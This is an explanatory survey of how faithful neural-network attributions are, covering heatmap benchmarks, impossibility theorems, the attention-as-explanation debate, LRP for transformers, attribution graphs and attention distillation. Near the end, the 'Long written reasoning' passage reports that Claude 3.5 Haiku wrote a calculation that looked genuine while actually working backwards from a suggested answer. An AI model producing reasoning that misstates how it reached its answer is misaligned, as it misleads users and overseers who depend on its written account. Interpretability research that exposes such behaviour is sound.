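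For each test image they removed the five parts one at a time, recorded the change in the class score, and compared the order of these changes with the order of the parts' brightness in the heatmap. Their published scores run from 0 to 1, with 0.5 meaning no relation. Converted back to ordinary rank correlations, some of them are:

| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
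| Grad-CAM | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| RISE | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| Gradient times input | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

All three networks were at least 98% accurate. Grad-CAM did best on VGG-16, whose several fully connected layers expose it to the averaging fault, and very badly on ResNet-50, where averaging is harmless. So the averaging fault can't be the main source of error here. Hesse and colleagues suggest that coarse heatmaps suffer because the parts are small, but this doesn't explain why integrated gradients, which works pixel by pixel, also did worst on ResNet-50.

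Redundancy may explain some of it. If a network can identify a species from any three parts, removing one part barely changes its output, and the ranking of five tiny changes is mostly noise. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that removing parts one at a time assumes the network treats them separately, which may not be true.

Heatmaps did better at picking out a set of parts that was sufficient for the network's answer. When the researchers kept only the parts that integrated gradients marked as important, ResNet-50 gave the same answer 94% of the time. When they used Grad-CAM instead, ResNet-50 gave the same answer 74% of the time and VGG-16 did so 97% of the time.

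They also generated heatmaps for two wrong species, each sharing a different pair of parts with the bird in the picture, and checked whether each heatmap favoured the pair its species shared. Guessing would be right half the time. Grad-CAM was right 93% of the time on VGG-16, 78% on ResNet-50 and 48% on the transformer.

Networks designed to explain themselves can also do badly. The classifier from *This Looks Like That*, which compares patches of a photograph with stored examples, had a rank correlation of −0.52, the worst in the study, though Hesse and colleagues point out that comparisons between such different kinds of explanation are rough. Of 1,000 matched patches, only 510 touched the same kind of part as the stored example, and about a quarter touched no part of the bird. It would be hard to call those matches reasons that a person could follow.

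### The pointing game

The pointing game is a simpler test, which researchers also use in incremental learning. It counts how often the brightest point of a heatmap falls on the labelled object, so it needs only photographs with the objects marked. It would be a reasonable test of faithfulness if networks always recognised objects from the objects' own pixels.

The pointing game tests whether the peak of a heatmap falls on the object. Unless we already know that the network uses the object, this measures the heatmap's plausibility rather than its faithfulness. Draelos and Carin give the examples of a network that recognises trains by the tracks and boats by the water. A faithful heatmap for a boat would highlight the water and fail the test, while an unfaithful one that always highlighted the boat would pass. Their argument is about measures of overlap between a heatmap and an object, but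 it applies equally to the position of the peak.

Draelos and Carin's results show that a heatmap can overlap better with an object while being less accurate about what the network used. On their modified ResNet-34, HiResCAM provably gives the exact contribution of each cell, and Grad-CAM doesn't. Yet Grad-CAM's heatmaps overlapped more with the objects (31.8% versus 29.1%), and crowd workers judged them more focused on the object for most classes. Grad-CAM tends to highlight more of the object than the network used, which raises its overlap score.

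A heatmap can also hit the right object by chance. If an object fills 60% of a photograph, a point placed at random will hit it 60% of the time. Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so a heatmap that was always a dot at the centre would do better than random without using any information from the network.

The pointing game is more informative when the network fails without the object, as Yang and Kim's object classifier does. A peak in the background is then probably an error. A hit is still weak evidence, because the game checks only the heatmap's highest point and accepts any part of the object. If both positions in the two-cell example were on the bird, Grad-CAM would score a hit even though its peak was at the position that contributed nothing.

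## What can a heatmap never guarantee?

Some of the faults described so far can be fixed. HiResCAM, for example, avoids the error that averaging gradients causes in Grad-CAM. Other limits apply to whole families of attribution methods, because two models can behave in opposite ways near an input and still get identical attributions.

### Same attribution, opposite behaviour

Take two models with a single input x, where the baseline is 0 and the actual input is 1:

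f(x) = x and g(x) = 4x − 3x²

| x | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 1 |
| g(x) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.17 | 1 |

Both outputs go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so integrated gradients gives x an attribution of 1 in both cases. SHAP and occlusion do the same. But at x = 1 the slope of f is 1, while the slope of g is 4 − 6 = −2. Raising x slightly would therefore raise f and lower g, and nobody could predict the direction from the attribution.

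Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their theorem concerns methods that are both complete and linear. Completeness, as before, means that the attributions add up to the change in output from the baseline to the input. Linearity means that combining two models combines their attributions φ in the same way:

φ(x, f + λg) = φ(x, f) + λφ(x, g)

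Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

The theorem also assumes that the model comes from a moderately rich class, roughly one containing models that have the same attributions but bend differently near the input. Neural networks easily meet this condition. A single ReLU can imitate g. The network 2x − 4·ReLU(x − 0.75) rises to 1.5, falls back to 1, and has a slope of −2 at the input. If the class contained only straight lines, an attribution of 1 would guarantee a slope of 1.

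Now suppose someone uses the attributions to answer a yes-or-no question about the model's behaviour near the input, such as whether raising x raises the output. Sensitivity is the chance of correctly answering yes, and specificity the chance of correctly answering no, each taken for the least favourable model in the class. The theorem gives

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

which is no better than flipping a coin. The reason is simple. If one model for which the answer is yes and another for which it is no have the same attributions, any rule based on the attributions must treat them alike. If it answers yes with probability p for both, it is right with probability p for one and 1 − p for the other.

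Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to three tasks: describing a model's behaviour near an input, finding spurious features, and recourse (telling people what they could change to get a different decision). If x were an applicant's income and the output a credit score, more income would raise the score under f and lower it under g. A spurious feature can also go undetected. The function 4x(1 − x) is 0 at both ends and 1 in the middle, but integrated gradients gives x an attribution of 0, as it would for a model that ignores x.

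This worst-case result shows that attributions alone cannot guarantee a correct answer, but not how often they mislead on the networks people train. An attribution of 1 is still correct about the change from the baseline. And a nonzero attribution from integrated gradients proves that the output responds to the feature somewhere on the path from the baseline to the input.

The theorem doesn't cover the plain gradient, because the gradient isn't complete. The gradient gives the right sign for very small steps but does badly on larger ones. At x = 1, the slope of g implies that lowering x to 0.2 would raise the output to 2.6, but the output actually falls to 0.68. Grad-CAM isn't complete either, because it sets negative totals to zero, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

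The theorem shows that satisfying completeness and linearity, as integrated gradients does, doesn't make a method reliable for these tasks. Sarpong and Commey describe it differently, as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

### Adding the same amount to every class score

Gradients of class scores have a separate problem, which Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, traced to the last step of a classifier. The softmax turns the scores fᵢ into probabilities:

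pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

Adding the same amount to every score multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by the same factor, so the probabilities stay the same. The amount can vary with the image. For any smooth function s(x), the scores fᵢ(x) + s(x) give the same probabilities as fᵢ(x) for every image, but their gradients differ by the gradient of s.

Suppose a network has two classes, flicker and sparrow, with scores x and −x. At x = 1, the probability of flicker is 0.88 and the gradient of the flicker score is +1. Subtracting 3x from both scores makes them −2x and −4x. The probability is still 0.88, but the flicker score's gradient is now −2.

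For photographs, s could be a weighted sum of the pixels, with weights that trace the outline of a cat. This would add the outline to the gradient for every class and every photograph without changing any prediction. Integrated gradients would also change if it is computed from class scores. So two networks that make the same predictions can have very different heatmaps.

Gradients of probabilities escape this, because the probabilities are the same function of the image before and after the shift. The algebra is easiest to see for the usual training loss, −log pᵢ:

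∇(−log pᵢ) = −∇fᵢ + Σⱼ pⱼ∇fⱼ

If every ∇fⱼ grows by ∇s, the first term changes by −∇s and, because the probabilities sum to one, the second changes by +∇s, so the changes cancel. In the flicker example, the gradient of the probability is 0.21 with either pair of scores. The gradient of the difference between two class scores doesn't change either, because both scores shift by the same amount.

Saliency maps based on probabilities can still be unreliable. Srinivas and Fleuret show that adding a small, rapid ripple ε·sin(mx) to the loss changes it by at most ε but can change its slope by m × ε. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the loss changes by at most 0.001, while its slope can change by 10. When a network is very confident, the gradient of the loss is also close to zero, so noise can easily obscure it.

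Ordinary training doesn't deliberately add cat outlines to the scores, but it doesn't stop the scores from all shifting by the same amount either, because the usual loss depends only on the probabilities. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore asked why gradient heatmaps often look sensible. They hypothesise that a class score also acts as a rough measure of how typical an image is of that class (an unnormalised log-density), and that its gradient reflects what such images look like.

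They tested this with an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. One version had an extra training term that made its scores a better model of the images, and another had a term that made them a worse one. Accuracy dropped from 78.0% to 72.2% in the first version and 74.9% in the second. The researchers then replaced the pixels that each network's gradients ranked lowest with the image's mean value and measured accuracy again. It held up well in the first version and worst in the second.

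The more surprising result came from giving all the damaged images to the ordinary network. Gradients from the network with the better image model were more accurate than the ordinary network's own gradients at identifying pixels it could do without. This is easier to explain if a gradient heatmap mostly shows where images of a class carry their information than if it reveals one particular network's reasons.

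Srinivas and Fleuret advise practitioners to avoid explanations based on score gradients. They warn that removal tests that track the class score have the same weakness, and recommend tracking probabilities or accuracy instead.

### A good fit in one place

Attribution methods disagree partly because they approximate the model on different sets of inputs. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) showed that eight popular methods all fit a simple linear model to the network on some set of altered inputs. The plain gradient uses inputs extremely close to the original, while the other seven use noisy, faded or partly masked copies. Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation don't work this way.

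A linear model that fits well on one set of altered inputs may fit badly on another. Han and colleagues prove that for any explanation that is accurate in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its largest error is at least

d(f, G) = the smallest worst-case error that any model in the simple class G can achieve over all inputs

For example, if the model is g(x) = 4x − 3x², the gradient at x = 1 corresponds to the line 3 − 2x, which is off by only 0.03 at x = 0.9 but by 3 at x = 0. Integrated gradients corresponds to the line x, which is exact at 0 and 1 but off by 0.75 halfway between. Every linear explanation of g is off by at least 0.375 somewhere between 0 and 1. If the model were itself a straight line, one explanation could be right everywhere.

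Han and colleagues saw the effect in a small neural network that predicts life expectancy from 20 facts about a country. They altered the features that each method ranked as least important, which should barely change the prediction if the ranking is good. When they set those features to zero, integrated gradients, gradient times input, occlusion, LIME and KernelSHAP did best. When they added random noise instead, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad did best. The best methods therefore depended on the test, and they consider it futile to look for the best explanation without specifying the input changes whose effects it should predict.

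They do suggest a minimum requirement that an explanation should reproduce the model exactly when the model is simple enough. On a linear model, the gradient passes because it returns the weights. Integrated gradients fails because it returns each input's contribution, which is the weight multiplied by the input. So even this requirement favours asking how sensitive the output is to each input over asking how much each input contributed.

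### Ways around the limits

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know about a model, then running it repeatedly to find out. They found that this can outperform many attribution methods that are more complex. Evaluating f and g at 0.9 and at 1 is enough to tell them apart, because f rises from 0.90 to 1 and g falls from 1.17 to 1. Adebayo and colleagues used this approach, rather than a heatmap, to establish that a network relied on a hospital tag. However, someone has to think of the tag first, and the altered images may be unlike any the network was trained on.

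A second way out is to restrict the class of models. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, start with all the models that someone considers possible and that match the known prediction, and ask how much an explanation narrows them down. They call an explanation informative if

Rₙ(models matching the prediction and the explanation) < Rₙ(models matching the prediction)

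where Rₙ, the Rademacher complexity, measures how well a set of models can fit random labels at n random points. An explanation that rules out a few models but leaves the rest just as flexible doesn't count.

By this standard, gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function with bounded output, because changing such a function in a tiny region around the input can always give it the required gradient and leave it free to do anything elsewhere. This holds even if the function must be nearly a straight line, as long as it may have tiny wiggles. SHAP draws on a much larger part of the input space, yet it is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, because such trees can satisfy the SHAP equations and still fit any labels at the sampled points.

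Gradients become informative if there is a limit on how steep the function can be and how quickly its slope can change. For example, if the slope of g is −2 at x = 1 and can change by at most 6 per unit of x, then g must be falling everywhere between 2/3 and 1. SHAP becomes informative for trees of limited depth, given enough sample points. Alternatively, whoever supplies a gradient can guarantee that it changes slowly within a stated distance of the input.

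Günther and colleagues call current explanations of this kind "meaningless" without such assurances, and doubt that they would be appropriate under Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, which provides a right to an explanation. "Meaningless" seems too strong, since a gradient still gives the correct slope at one point, and trained networks are not arbitrary functions. Günther and colleagues' results are also for tabular data, not photographs. But they are right that anyone who wants to draw wider conclusions from an attribution has to show that the model is smooth or simple enough to support those conclusions.

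In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) blame the requirements placed on attribution methods. They prove that if a method is complete and linear and assigns zero to features the model ignores, its attributions equal the gradient times the change from the baseline, plus a remainder. Under a further continuity condition, the remainder is at most L·d·M/2, where M measures the model's curvature, d is the number of features and L is a constant that depends on the method and the input. All such methods therefore nearly agree when the model is nearly linear. The bound is much weaker for photographs because d can exceed 100,000.

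They keep linearity, drop the other two requirements, and build attributions from functions that equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside. In their simplest two-feature version, a feature's attribution is the model's average output when that feature keeps its value and the other varies from 0 to 1. The problem in the example remains. If we add a second feature that both f and g ignore, the attribution for x at x = 1 is still 1 in both models, and the ignored feature now gets 0.5 in one model and 1 in the other. Different building-block functions give different methods, and the framework makes that choice explicit but doesn't settle which method is right.

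*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete, even for simple models. The proof has been checked by computer in Lean. "Complete" here means that the ranking always decides which of two features comes first, not that attributions add up. Imagine two equally accurate bird classifiers, one relying more on the flicker's head and the other on its breast. A faithful ranking has to put the head first for one and the breast first for the other, so it can't be stable across both.

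*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) also proves an impossibility result for correlated features, and shows that one correlated group is enough to cause it. It proposes scoring groups of features instead of individual ones. A classifier that needs the head and the breast together could then give the pair one score, without dividing the credit between them.

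## Do attention weights and attributions explain language models?

Attention weights seem to explain a language model's output without further analysis, so researchers began colouring words by their weights and reading the result as a heatmap. Unlike a Grad-CAM heatmap, the weights are part of the model's computation, but a word with a high weight isn't necessarily the reason for the output. In 2019 researchers disagreed about whether high weights do identify the reasons for an output.

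### The 2019 debate

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, set two requirements. If attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction. Jain and Wallace tested recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text word by word. Their networks produced a vector hₜ for each word, and one attention layer combined the vectors using weights αₜ that add up to one:

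h = Σₜ αₜhₜ

The final classifier sees only h.

For the first requirement, they compared the attention weights with gradients and with leave-one-out scores. Leave-one-out, the text version of occlusion, deletes one word and records how much the output changes. On IMDb film reviews, the average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between attention and leave-one-out was 0.30 for one predicted class and 0.33 for the other. The two measures therefore ranked a pair of words in the same order about two thirds of the time, compared with half by chance. Across all tasks, the average correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.49.

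For the second requirement, they kept the trained network fixed and changed only the attention weights. In one negative review, the word "waste" had the highest weight. They found other weights that emphasised "was" instead, and the output stayed at 0.01, where 0 means negative. Shuffling that review's weights at random typically changed the output by 0.006. They found similar alternatives for many other texts. However, for hospital notes that the network classified as describing diabetes, moving the weights did change the output, probably because a word like "diabetic" is enough to determine the label.

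The weights can be irrelevant to the output. Suppose a text has two words, whose vectors would give scores of 3 and −1 on their own. Weights of 0.75 and 0.25 give a total of 2, and swapping them gives 0. But if both vectors would give 3, the total is 3 whatever the weights are. Recurrent networks can easily produce vectors that give the same score, because they carry information from one word to the next. The vector at "was" may already contain the information that the reviewer wasted their time.

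Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set a lower standard by asking only whether attention weights show which vectors matter to the rest of the network, not how those vectors relate to the original words. They set some weights to zero, rescaled the others to add up to one, and checked whether the predicted class changed. In networks that attend to whole sentences, removing the sentence with the highest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one. But for 84% to 90% of the texts, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the prediction. Redundancy probably explains part of this, since several sentences may each be enough to show that a question is about sport.

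Serrano and Smith then removed vectors one after another until the prediction changed. If attention ranks the vectors well, this should take few removals. They compared attention's ranking with a ranking by the gradient of the output with respect to each attention weight. In every network that mixed context into its word vectors, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many texts as attention did. When they trained networks in which each vector stood for a single word, predictions changed after far fewer removals, and attention did about as well as the gradient, or better. So mixing context seems to be a large part of why attention ranked the vectors poorly.

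Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the altered weights. Jain and Wallace had changed the weights separately for each text, without changing the part of the network that computes them, so they hadn't shown that a trained network would produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention is meant to provide *an* explanation, so finding another one doesn't make the first false.

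They first tested whether the networks needed attention by training versions that gave every word the same weight. This hardly affected performance on two news datasets, where the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934. On tasks like these, finding that altered weights leave predictions unchanged is therefore weak evidence about attention. Attention made more difference on the diabetes notes, where the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They also retrained the ordinary network from eight random starting points. Attention already varied a great deal between these runs on the notes without diabetes, so different weights there were less surprising.

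Next they trained complete networks to imitate the original predictions with different attention, by minimising

L = TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ · KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

The first term is the difference between the new network's predictions ŷₐ and the original network's predictions ŷ_b. The second term rewards a difference in attention, and λ sets the size of the reward. On IMDb, one such network kept an F1 score of 0.906, and its predictions differed from the original network's by only 0.014 on average. Its attention differed by 0.405 in Jensen–Shannon divergence, which has a maximum of about 0.69. So two trained networks can give nearly the same answers with quite different attention weights, although Jain and Wallace's method exaggerated how easily the weights can change.

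Finally, Wiegreffe and Pinter used the weights to guide a simpler network that looks at each word without its context. These are its F1 scores:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST (film review sentences) | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original network's attention | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
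| Network trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network did better with the original attention than with weights it learned itself, and on three of the four tasks it did much worse with the alternative attention. This is good evidence that ordinary training puts attention on words that are useful for the task. It is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because those words were useful to a second network, and the original may have relied on something else.

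Much of the disagreement is about what counts as an explanation. Jain and Wallace wanted to know which words were responsible for the output. Wiegreffe and Pinter say that whether attention explains the output depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one. They concede that their results should make anyone looking for "one true, faithful interpretation" in attention hesitate.

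Later researchers have mostly treated attention weights as a clue that needs checking. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists several attempts to improve them, such as making most of the weights zero or accounting for the size of the vectors they multiply. It also mentions that Bastings and Filippova asked in 2020 why researchers should worry about whether attention is faithful when attribution methods already exist. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) still presents attention over the sentences of a legal case as a partial explanation, citing Wiegreffe and Pinter's argument. It sensibly tests this explanation by removing the sentences with the highest weights to see whether the predictions change.

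### Following attention through a transformer

The 2019 experiments used one or two attention layers on top of a network that processes words in order. A transformer stacks many attention layers, and after the first one, each position holds a mixture of information from several words. A high weight in the tenth layer points to a position, but the information there may have come from elsewhere in the text.

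Attention rollout tries to trace it back. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, start with the matrix of attention weights W for each layer, averaged over its parallel attention units. To allow for the skip connection around each attention layer, they average W with the identity matrix I before multiplying the layers together:

A⁽ˡ⁾ = ½W⁽ˡ⁾ + ½I and R⁽ˡ⁾ = A⁽ˡ⁾R⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾

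For example, suppose a model with two layers processes a two-word text, and both layers have the same attention weights. The first word gives 0.2 of its attention to itself and 0.8 to the second, while the second gives 0.6 to the first and 0.4 to itself. The rows of A are then (0.6, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.7), and multiplying A by itself gives (0.48, 0.52) and (0.39, 0.61). Based on the raw weights, the first position appears to draw 80% of its information from the second word, but after rollout the figure is 52%.

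Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They replaced each word with an "unknown" marker and recorded the effect on the prediction. In the last layer, the average rank correlation with these effects was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. A variant called attention flow, which treats the weights as pipe capacities and computes the largest possible flow from each word, reached 0.70. All three did badly on film reviews with DistilBERT, a pretrained transformer. Their correlations with input gradients were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

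Rollout uses only the attention weights. It ignores the value vectors those weights multiply and the feedforward layers, which transform each position separately between attention layers. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that language models store factual knowledge in the feedforward layers. If a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" using a fact stored there, rollout cannot show that step.

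AttnLRP extends layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards and shares it out, to the whole transformer. An attention layer multiplies weights by values, and AttnLRP gives half of the relevance of each product to the weight and half to the value. The relevance of the weights then has to pass back through the softmax that produced them. If the softmax turns inputs xᵢ into weights sᵢ, and Rⱼ is the relevance arriving at weight j, input i receives

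Rᵢ′ = xᵢ(Rᵢ − sᵢ Σⱼ Rⱼ)

For inputs of 1 and 0, the softmax weights are 0.73 and 0.27. If a relevance of 1 arrives at the first weight and none at the second, the first input receives 1 × (1 − 0.73) = 0.27 and the second receives nothing. The remaining 0.73 goes to a bias term. Achtibat and colleagues justify this by pointing out that a softmax produces positive weights even when all its inputs are zero, so part of its output doesn't come from the inputs. They report that AttnLRP beat the alternatives on faithfulness tests for several large models, including Llama 2 and Mixtral.

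*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the equal split makes attributions depend on the order of multiplication, even though the function is the same. For example, if a network computes 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 as (2 × 3) × 4, the 4 receives 12, and the 2 and 3 receive 6 each. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), the 2 receives 12, and the 3 and 4 receive 6 each. Leave-one-out gives 24 to every number in both cases, because setting any of them to zero makes the product zero.

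### Removing words

Most tests of text attributions remove words, much as deletion tests remove pixels. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of seven language tasks, turned this into two scores. A rationale r is the set of words that an explanation selects from a text x, and m is the model's probability for the class it originally predicted:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

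sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

A good rationale has a high comprehensiveness score, because removing it hurts the prediction, and a sufficiency score near zero, because the rationale alone supports the same prediction.

A model might give the review "Dull, and a waste of time" a 0.95 chance of being negative. If the rationale is only "waste", removing that word might lower the probability to 0.90, because "dull" is still there, while keeping only that word might give 0.93. Sufficiency is then an excellent 0.02, but comprehensiveness is a poor 0.05. If the rationale contains both "dull" and "waste", removing them might lower the probability to 0.40, for a comprehensiveness of 0.55. Removing words may also make the text unnatural to the model, as grey holes do to a photograph.

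The ERASER datasets include passages that people marked as evidence. DeYoung and colleagues use an explanation's agreement with these passages to measure its plausibility, and say that how best to measure faithfulness is an open question. The group, which includes Jain and Wallace, also says that attention weights don't in general give faithful explanations.

You and colleagues tested several attribution methods on BERT, the transformer that Kokhlikyan and colleagues also used for film reviews. The first score in the table for each dataset is the correlation with leave-one-out. For the second, they removed words from most to least relevant and then in the opposite order, and took the difference between the two results. Higher is better for both:

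| Method | SST, agreement with leave-one-out | SST, removal score | IMDb, agreement with leave-one-out | IMDb, removal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

CP-LRP is an older version that treats the attention weights as constants and sends all the relevance through the values, so none passes through the softmax. It agrees with leave-one-out on SST better than AttnLRP does, which suggests that the softmax rule causes many of AttnLRP's errors there. When You and colleagues treated the weights as constants in only some layers, the change helped most in the middle and later ones.

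Both versions of LRP clearly beat rollout, but leave-one-out is a doubtful standard for long texts. In a long review, the same opinion usually appears more than once, so deleting a single word rarely matters. On IMDb, removing words in the order given by AttnLRP or CP-LRP separated important from unimportant words about twice as well as removing them in leave-one-out's order. The results also weaken Jain and Wallace's first requirement. Integrated gradients had no correlation with leave-one-out here, so if disagreement with leave-one-out rules out attention as an explanation, it rules out integrated gradients too.

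### SHAP and internal features

Attributions can also score what happens inside a model. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Each number is the activation of one learned feature, which often responds to something recognisable, such as a topic or a tone. Researchers can raise or lower a feature's activation, convert the list back into ordinary activations, and see how the model's output changes. This technique, called steering, provides a direct check on attributions.

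Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested SHAP on GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. They used 32,768 features from its seventh layer and single-sentence film reviews. They first trained a probe, a small separate classifier, to predict from the features whether a review was positive. SHAP then scored each feature's contribution to the probe's answer. Next, they steered features inside GPT-2 and measured the change in its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. The main comparison covered 116 features that a linear probe used and that were active in at least 5% of reviews.

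SHAP's importance scores correlated weakly with the size of the features' effects. The rank correlation was 0.256 for a linear probe and 0.279 for a small neural network, both significant after correction for multiple tests. SHAP did not predict whether a feature would push GPT-2 towards "wonderful" or "awful" (correlations of −0.054 and −0.157, neither significant). The linear probe's own weights predicted the direction better, with a correlation of 0.410.

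The failure on direction is weaker evidence against SHAP than it seems. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged each feature's SHAP values over 2,000 reviews. For a linear probe, that average equals the feature's weight times the difference between its mean activation in those reviews and in 100 background reviews. If a feature has a weight of 2 and a mean activation of 0.48 in the reviews and 0.50 in the background, its average SHAP value is 2 × (0.48 − 0.50) = −0.04, which suggests a negative effect even though the weight is positive. Since both samples come from the same dataset, the sign of the average depends largely on chance.

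SHAP values for individual reviews avoid this problem and did slightly better. Xie and Al-Moubayed switched features off one at a time in 100 reviews, counting only active features. The average correlation with the direction of the effect was 0.144 for the linear probe and 0.094 for the neural network, compared with −0.311 and −0.438 for the averaged values. Individual SHAP values also seemed far better at ranking importance, but that advantage disappeared when the researchers excluded inactive features. Switching off an inactive feature has no effect, so a method can score well just by identifying which features are active.

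They also edited sentences to change the sentiment in a known way. When they added a clause expressing sentiment, SHAP separated the features that changed from randomly chosen ones with a score of 0.792, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they deleted the only sentiment word, the score was 0.520, even though GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction 77% of the time. The deleted word was harder to detect, as missing watermarks were in the image experiments.

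The SHAP values are exact for the linear probe, but the steering measured effects in GPT-2, so some of the disagreement may mean that the probe and GPT-2 use the features differently. The weak link with importance is also fragile, since none of the correlations survived correction when the analysis was repeated on random sets of 20 features. Still, SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input agreed with one another much better (0.42 to 0.80) than with the measured effects, so agreement between attribution methods is poor evidence that any of them is right.

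### Attribution graphs

In March 2025 Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, which trace how internal features influence one another on the way to an output. The researchers train a substitute for the model's feedforward layers, built from sparse features like those of an autoencoder. For one prompt, they fix the attention weights at the values the model actually used and add error terms for whatever the substitute fails to reproduce. The remaining connections between features are linear, so the direct influence of feature s on feature t is simply

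influence = aₛ × wₛₜ

where aₛ is the activation of s and wₛₜ is the strength of the connection. The graph shows the strongest of these influences. It therefore makes a claim about intermediate steps, which a heatmap over the input words doesn't.

For a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The researchers checked this by replacing the Texas features with California ones in the original model, and its answer changed to "Sacramento". This is much stronger evidence than a heatmap that highlights "Dallas", because the heatmap would look the same if the model had memorised the answer without using Texas as an intermediate step.

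Anthropic said that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts its researchers tried, and that its published examples were successes. Because the attention weights are fixed, a graph doesn't show why the model attended to one word rather than another, which is sometimes the crucial step. It can also miss features that matter because they were suppressed, and its error terms have no interpretation. A graph can look faithful even if the substitute computes the answer differently from the original, so the interventions are essential. In July 2025, Anthropic researchers addressed part of the attention problem by tracing attention weights back to the features that produce them.

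### Long written reasoning

Many language models now write long chains of reasoning before they answer. Deleting a step and checking whether the answer changes is a poor way to find out which steps the answer depended on. Suppose a model writes "12 × 7 = 84", then "84 + 6 = 90", and answers 90. If we delete only the first step, the answer will probably stay the same, because the second step still contains the 84. Leave-one-out would then score the multiplication as unimportant. If we delete the first step and have the model rewrite everything after it, the model may work out 84 again and still answer 90.

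The experiments above don't validate attributions over chains like this. You et al. tested BERT, which classified reviews without writing any reasoning, and Xie and Al-Moubayed used single sentences. Anthropic's researchers said in 2025 that understanding a graph took a few hours even for prompts of tens of words, and that the method would have to improve to handle reasoning thousands of words long.

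"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes a test in which Claude 3.5 Haiku was given a difficult maths problem and a suggested answer. The model appeared to write out a calculation, but a graph of its internal computation indicated that it had worked backwards from the suggested answer to choose an intermediate result that would lead to it. An attribution over the written steps could correctly show that the final answer depended on that intermediate result, but it would not show where the intermediate result came from.

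## How do networks preserve heatmaps while learning new classes?

Training a network to reproduce another network's heatmap began as a way to improve small networks, and researchers later adapted it to prevent forgetting. Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016), in *Paying More Attention to Attention*, trained a small student network to respond most strongly to the same parts of an image as a larger, more accurate teacher. At each position in a layer, they squared the activations of all the feature maps Aᵏ and added them up:

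Qᵢⱼ = Σₖ (Aᵏᵢⱼ)²

They call Q an attention map, although their networks have no attention layers. Q doesn't involve a class score or a gradient, so it shows where the layer is most active but not which class that activity supports. The student then minimises

L = L_C + (β/2) Σ ‖ Q_S/‖Q_S‖₂ − Q_T/‖Q_T‖₂ ‖₂

L_C is the ordinary classification loss, which is high when the student gives the correct label a low probability. The second term adds up, over several layers, the distance between the student's map Q_S and the teacher's map Q_T, and β sets its weight. The length ‖Q‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Dividing each map by its length removes differences in overall brightness, so the loss compares only the patterns. Zagoruyko and Komodakis stress that this step is necessary for training to succeed.

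On CIFAR-10, training one small student network to match its teacher's maps cut its error rate from 8.77% to 7.93%. Making the student copy all of the teacher's activations, which the maps summarize, helped less (8.51%). Ordinary distillation, which matches outputs, lowered the error rate to 7.41% for this pair of networks, but did worse than map matching for some others. On ImageNet, matching maps lowered ResNet-18's error rate from 30.4% to 29.3%.

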